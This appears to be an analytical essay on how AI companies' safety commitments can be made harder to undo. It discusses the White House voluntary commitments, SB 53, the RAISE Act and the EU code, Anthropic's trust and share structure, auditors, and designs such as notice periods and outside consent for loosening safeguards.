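The easiest way to make a safety commitment harder to undo is to make it in public, so that breaking it is embarrassing. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, including commitments to test their models for dangerous abilities and to protect the models' weights from theft.

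In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked whether companies had kept their commitments. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each worded exactly as in the original text. They then searched each company's own publications up to the end of 2024 for evidence that it had met each indicator. A company scored one point for each indicator with enough evidence and zero otherwise.

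The 16 companies scored 53% on average, ranging from 83% for OpenAI to 13% for Apple. The six highest scorers were all members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for the leading developers. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

These figures don't mean that companies broke half their promises, because most of the commitments didn't require them to publish anything, and a company has good reason to keep quiet about how it guards its weights. Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. Some of the lowest scorers on security mostly don't develop models of their own, so the promise hardly applied to them. The study also covers only one point in time, so it can't show whether any company started well and then slipped.

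Wang and colleagues found that outsiders could confirm only about half of what the companies had promised, and a promise that nobody can check has a low K. The White House had not set up a way to monitor the commitments. Wang and colleagues recommend more precise wording, promises suited to each company's business, and a public progress report, perhaps six months after signing.

The government later rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, while nobody formally withdrew the companies' commitments. But a company has little reason to withdraw a commitment it can ignore with almost no consequences.

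### What the law requires when a framework changes

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that most management of AI risk is still voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have begun to make parts of it law. Three texts deal directly with changes to a frontier safety framework: California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53; New York's RAISE Act, as amended by the State Senate's *S. 8828*; and the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), whose safety chapter is by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues.

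| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | In force from January 2027 | Voluntary, as one way of showing compliance with the EU's AI Act |
| Changes covered | "Material" ones | "Material" ones | All |
| What the company must do | Publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days | The same | Record how and why it made the change, and send the full text to the EU's AI Office within five business days |
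| Minimum content | A list of topics to cover | The same list, "in detail" | At least the state of the art |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | None in the code itself |

Both American laws apply in full only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. They require a company to follow the framework it has published, which turns a voluntary promise into a duty. But the company writes the framework and may weaken it at any time if it gives a reason.

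The rules on changes are also loose. SB 53 does not define "material modification", as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out, so a company must decide for itself whether a change is material. The 30 days it has to explain a change appear to start when it makes the change. A company could therefore lower a protection, release a model the next day and explain the change nearly a month later, although it would have to publish a summary of the model's risk assessment at release.

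The fines are small compared with a large AI company's revenue. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, which is about $128,000 a minute. SB 53's maximum fine equals about eight minutes of that revenue. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that New York's amendment also lowered the RAISE Act's maximum fines, which had been $10 million and $30 million.

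K includes more than the fine, because a lawsuit by a state attorney general would also bring bad publicity and might force a company to hand over documents. Both laws also forbid materially false statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk. This helps against a company that pretends to keep a promise, but not against one that openly rewrites it. Only the attorney general can sue for these violations, so the threat of a lawsuit depends on one elected official's priorities.

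New York's law may become the stronger of the two. It sets up an office in the state's financial regulator that can fill gaps by writing further rules on reporting and publication, without waiting for the legislature.

The European code goes further than requiring a changelog. Companies that sign it must also review their framework at least once a year and record any failure to follow it. The framework has to list the protections needed at each level of risk. It also has to match the state of the art, which stops one company from falling far behind the others. This requirement may do less if all the leading companies weaken their frameworks together, since each could then cite the others as the standard. The companies also write their own criteria for acceptable risk.

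Signing the Code of Practice is optional, and Meta refused in 2025, but the AI Act also applies to companies that don't sign. The European Commission's powers to demand information, get access to models and order recalls were due to begin on 2 August 2026, according to ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Act allows fines on these developers of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is more. At Anthropic's third-quarter revenue rate, 3% would be about $2 billion, or 11 days of revenue. The maximum fine would also grow with the company, as K must in a race.

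### Two documents for one promise

Just before California's SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published the Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with it and said that its older Responsible Scaling Policy would remain "our voluntary safety policy". OpenAI made a similar distinction on 28 May 2026. Its announcement called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach, and OpenAI (2026) states that this framework goes beyond legal requirements. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* states that it is the document that counts under SB 53.

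Gallagher objects that a company may now break its detailed promises without legal penalty, while the binding document is vague. She describes Anthropic's compliance framework as much thinner than its scaling policy, with levels of risk but no binding protections attached to them. An auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed the framework, because it is so easy to comply with.

The companies argue that a voluntary policy can be more ambitious if it isn't also a legal document. If any sentence could lead to a lawsuit, lawyers would remove whatever the company wasn't sure of achieving. Anthropic also wants its voluntary policy to follow its view of best practice, even where that differs from what regulators ask for.

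This argument is partly right, since lawyers might have cut targets like Anthropic's public goals for security research. But it can't justify moving every firm commitment out of the legal document, because a company could keep those commitments there and put its hopes in the voluntary one. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it pointed to its scaling policy as an example of what the law would formalise, so readers had reason to expect that the policy's main promises would become binding.

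Anthropic wrote in the post introducing the compliance framework that California's SB 53 ensured such commitments "can't be abandoned quietly". Two months later, it withdrew its promise to pause and published a long explanation. The law had little to do with that explanation, because the promise was in Anthropic's voluntary document. Even if the promise had been in the compliance framework, SB 53 would have required Anthropic only to publish the change and its reasons, which it did anyway.

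OpenAI's separation of the two documents may matter more. In February the Midas Project accused it of breaking California's law by not following the Preparedness Framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. Since May, anyone making a similar accusation has had to show that OpenAI violated the new document. This also narrows what employees can safely report under SB 53's whistleblower clause. OpenAI may not have separated the documents to avoid such complaints, since it also needed a document for Europe, where enforcement powers were about to begin.

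The new document is stricter than the old one in one respect, because it has no competitor clause and rules out releasing a model whose remaining risk is above an acceptable level. But OpenAI uses a "holistic judgment" to decide what is acceptable, and it describes most of its levels for loss of control as exploratory.

### Who can overrule whom

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is an attempt to make a safety commitment hard to undo by building it into the company's ownership. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the original design. The trust exists to serve a purpose rather than to enrich anyone. Its trustees hold a special class of stock that let them choose one of the company's five directors at first, then two and eventually three. They are also entitled to advance notice of some major decisions.

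When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it kept the trust and added a second layer of control. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the filing creates five classes of stock, of which the public can buy one. The trust elects most of the board. On almost everything else, a company made up of the seven co-founders holds a single share with 50.1% of the vote. The founders lose that control if the number of them in that company stays below three for 90 days.

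Anthropic's shares were trading by 20 November, according to Zinner (2026) in *Anthropic After the IPO*, but shareholders can't vote out a board that delays a profitable model. That protects the company well against one kind of pressure. Shareholders can still sell, though, and a falling share price would hurt employees who own stock. Anthropic has also committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing, by Mowshowitz's count, and it needs revenue to pay for that, however few votes its shareholders have.

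The structure does much less to stop the founders from changing their minds. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) says that the arrangement could shield long-term research from impatient investors but also concentrates power in a few hands. Mark Zuckerberg's control of Meta left him as free to drop his safeguards as to keep them. The trust was already in place when Anthropic gave up its promise to pause, and the policy gave the trust a right to be consulted but not a veto.

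Mowshowitz adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than for AI safety. Employees may be a better check than outside investors, since many joined because of the company's mission. But they also own shares, and in 2023 OpenAI's staff quickly defeated a board that they thought was endangering the company.

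The closest thing OpenAI has to a standing internal check is the Safety Advisory Group, the staff body whose advice the company's leaders can reject. The group also has no veto over changes to the rules. Under the Frontier Governance Framework, it is one of several parties that may propose a change, the legal department oversees the process, and important changes go to a committee of directors "for oversight". The text doesn't make clear whether the committee has to approve them.

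Giving the group a veto would make it more powerful, but would also give leaders more reason to fill it with people who agree with them. A smaller step would be to require leaders who overrule the group to do so in writing, send a copy to the directors, and publish a notice once the model is out. An executive who thinks the group is wrong could still go ahead, but would have to put their name to the decision.

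### Auditors and shared rules

An outside auditor raises K by making a breach harder to hide. Earlier versions of both state laws required one, but the final versions do not. An analysis by the California State Assembly shows that a draft of SB 53 included yearly third-party audits from 2030, a date chosen to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that New York dropped the audit requirement in its original bill.

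The federal government has since sought audits through voluntary agreement. AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of commitments, on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. The minimum standards for companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors will start before they have all the criteria for their audits.

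The accord improves on the 2023 commitments because it has dates, and because anyone can ask a company in January who its auditor is. It still relies on companies to hire their own examiners, which has proved dangerous in accounting. In 2000 Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and another $27 million for other work there, and it approved accounts that turned out to be badly misleading. An auditor would have less reason to be lenient if its fees came from a common fund and the company couldn't dismiss it.

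Gallagher argues that audits achieve little if companies write the standards. She wants AI to follow the model of American accounting, in which the Financial Accounting Standards Board, a private nonprofit with technical expertise, writes the rules for company accounts, and a federal regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees the board. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed something similar for AI. Under their plan, the government would decide what outcomes it wants, and licensed private bodies would compete to work out how to achieve them.

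The accounting board's record suggests that such a body could resist individual companies but not all of them at once. In the early 1990s the board wanted companies to count the stock options they gave employees as an expense. Companies objected, the Senate voted 88 to 9 for a resolution against the plan, and the board settled for requiring a footnote in the accounts. It made companies count the expense only in 2004, after Enron and other scandals had changed the politics. Letting the private bodies compete would add another risk, since companies might choose the most lenient one.

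OpenAI called in late 2026 for thresholds that all developers would share. Shared thresholds affect G instead of K. Part of what a company gains by breaking a promise to wait is that it avoids falling behind rivals who are not waiting, which was the main reason Anthropic gave for withdrawing its promise. A shared threshold removes that part of the gain if rivals really do stop, as the airbag law did for carmakers by applying to every car.

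Another part of G remains and may grow, because a company that secretly carries on while every other developer waits could gain a large lead. Shared thresholds therefore need more inspection than one company's promise does. They also have to cover developers in other countries, or the defensive part of G returns. Companies that negotiate a common threshold may settle on one that none of them expects to reach soon, so the call for shared thresholds is worth more if OpenAI supports particular numbers and someone outside the industry approves them.

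### Do rigid rules lock in mistakes?

People who write safety rules for AI are often wrong, and making a rule hard to undo also makes their mistakes harder to fix. Anthropic's first policy called for full testing every three months, which rushed the staff who did the tests. Gallagher reports that the commentator Dean Ball defends the flexibility of SB 53 because he thinks the technology is changing too fast for legislators to define the best standards.

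A durable rule should name the protection that has to exist and leave the technical details easier to change. Congress's eight-second limit on seat-belt buzzers shows the danger of writing such details into law, because it stayed there for 38 years. The airbag law worked better because it required airbags but left the regulator free to change the specification.

Companies are also less willing to make a commitment that is hard to undo. Facebook's staff obtained some election measures only because they called them temporary. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 80% of companies would adopt a safeguard they could drop at will, and would keep it for two years on average. Only 50% would adopt one that was hard to drop, but they would keep it for five. The first safeguard would provide an average of 1.6 years of protection per company, and the second would provide 2.5. The second would be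 worse than the first if fewer than 32% of companies adopted it.

Medical device regulation can allow products to change without leaving every change to the company's discretion. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) now lets the maker of an AI device describe in advance the changes it expects to make and how it will test them. If the FDA agrees, the maker can make those changes without a new application, but significant changes outside the plan still need one. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, compares six ways of governing AI and judges voluntary commitments to have the weakest design. He rates the FDA as strong on accountability because it can order recalls and withdraw a product's authorisation. These are one person's ratings, and the FDA once let AECL sell the Therac-25 without its interlocks.

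An AI developer could do the same with its framework. For example, it could state that it expects to replace a hacking test when models score above 90%, and describe how it will compare the new test with the old one. That replacement would then go through without delay, while unforeseen changes would receive closer scrutiny.

### Slowing a change down

Most of the changes that weakened safeguards in these cases took effect at once, on the authority of the people who wanted them. Four designs would slow such changes while still letting a company correct a bad rule. They should apply only to changes that loosen a safeguard, since people don't need protection from tighter ones. Some revisions loosen some requirements and tighten others. Anthropic's October 2024 revision, for example, required less frequent testing but more proof. Each change in such a revision would need separate treatment,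 and the company shouldn't be the only judge of which changes loosen a safeguard.

A **notice period** requires a company to announce a weaker rule before it takes effect, perhaps 60 days ahead, and to follow the old rule until then. This helps only if someone can use the time to influence the decision. Meta announced the end of its American fact-checking three months in advance, but the delay changed nothing because no one who objected had any power over the outcome. Twitter's users could not object to the end of its Covid policy until five days after it happened, though Musk would probably have ignored earlier objections.

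Requiring notice before a change takes effect would have made more difference where a company changed a test in order to pass it. Silicon Valley Bank would have had to wait to use its new assumption about deposits, and its breach would have stayed on record while managers could still sell bonds or keep their hedges. If the rule also covered changes of interpretation, OpenAI would have had to apply the disputed safeguards to GPT-5.3-Codex or delay the model. Such a rule could require a company to follow the stricter reading of any unclear passage until an amendment takes effect.

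A notice period needs an exception for emergencies, such as when a safeguard turns out to be dangerous. The exception should be temporary, or companies will routinely use it to avoid giving notice.

American law already requires AI developers to publish their reasons for material changes to their safety commitments, and Europe's code asks them to explain every change. The value of these requirements depends on whether anyone can reject a bad reason. The Supreme Court overturned the cancellation of the US rule on automatic crash protection because it found the government's reasons inadequate. Nobody has a comparable power to reject a developer's justification under SB 53, so a company can comply by publishing almost any reason.

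Even without a judge, a duty to give evidence would have helped in some cases. Meta would have had to support its claim that fact-checkers were biased, and Boeing would have had to show how many defects its remaining inspectors were missing. The duty would have changed little at Anthropic, which published its reasons at length and went ahead with the change.

**Outside consent** means that somebody outside the company's management has to agree before a safeguard is weakened. It would probably have changed more of the cases than any other design. Arizona could have refused to let Uber run its cars with one person until the company had tested the tablet. An inspector with authority over the Bhopal plant might well have refused to let it store a full tank of MIC without cooling. Anthropic could have given its trust a veto over withdrawing its promise to pause. The trustees might have agreed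 to the withdrawal, but they could also have demanded a shorter pause in exchange.

An outside reviewer who makes mistakes can still be useful. Suppose that half of the changes a company proposes are sound, and that the reviewer approves 90% of the sound ones and 30% of the unsound ones (these numbers are invented too). A quarter of the approved changes will be unsound, compared with half when the company decides alone. However, the reviewer will also block one in ten sound changes, at least temporarily.

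Companies can avoid scrutiny by choosing a friendly reviewer or getting rid of the one they have. Twitter's safety council had neither secure funding nor a vote on changes, and Meta's Oversight Board had secure funding but no vote. A reviewer needs both, along with a fixed term and enough technical staff to understand what it is approving. A government can act as the reviewer, but Smith & Wesson's agreement lapsed when the administration that wanted it left office.

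A company can set a safeguard to continue unless someone decides to end it, and set any exception to expire unless someone renews it. Facebook did the opposite with its 2020 election measures. If they had run automatically until the inauguration, most would probably still have been on when Trump called his supporters to Washington.

At Bhopal, it would have been useful for exceptions to the safety rules to expire by default. If permission to run without refrigeration had lapsed every 30 days, a named manager would have had to sign a new one each month, with the tank's contents and the list of broken equipment in front of him. He might have signed without reading it, but by October 1984 he would have been approving a full tank with no cooling and the scrubber on standby.

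A default can also cover the people who run a safeguard. A rule against loosening any limit without a chief risk officer in place would have stopped Silicon Valley Bank from easing its stress tests during the vacancy in 2022. OpenAI could automatically fund its new monitoring at a fixed share of what it spends on running its models, so that a later manager would have to ask for a cut rather than let the budget lapse.

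Defaults work best against neglect, and they require very few resources. They do not stop a leader who has already decided to undo a commitment, so they would not have stopped Musk, Zuckerberg or Anthropic's board.

A company can defeat any of these designs by first deleting the rule that contains it. A promise to give 60 days' notice gives no protection if the company can drop the promise overnight, so the rule has to cover its own removal too. The rule is safer in a document that managers can't amend alone, such as a law, a contract with a large customer or the company's charter. But people with enough votes can still change a charter. Anthropic's trust has no end date, but Lichtenberg notes that its powers can be amended.
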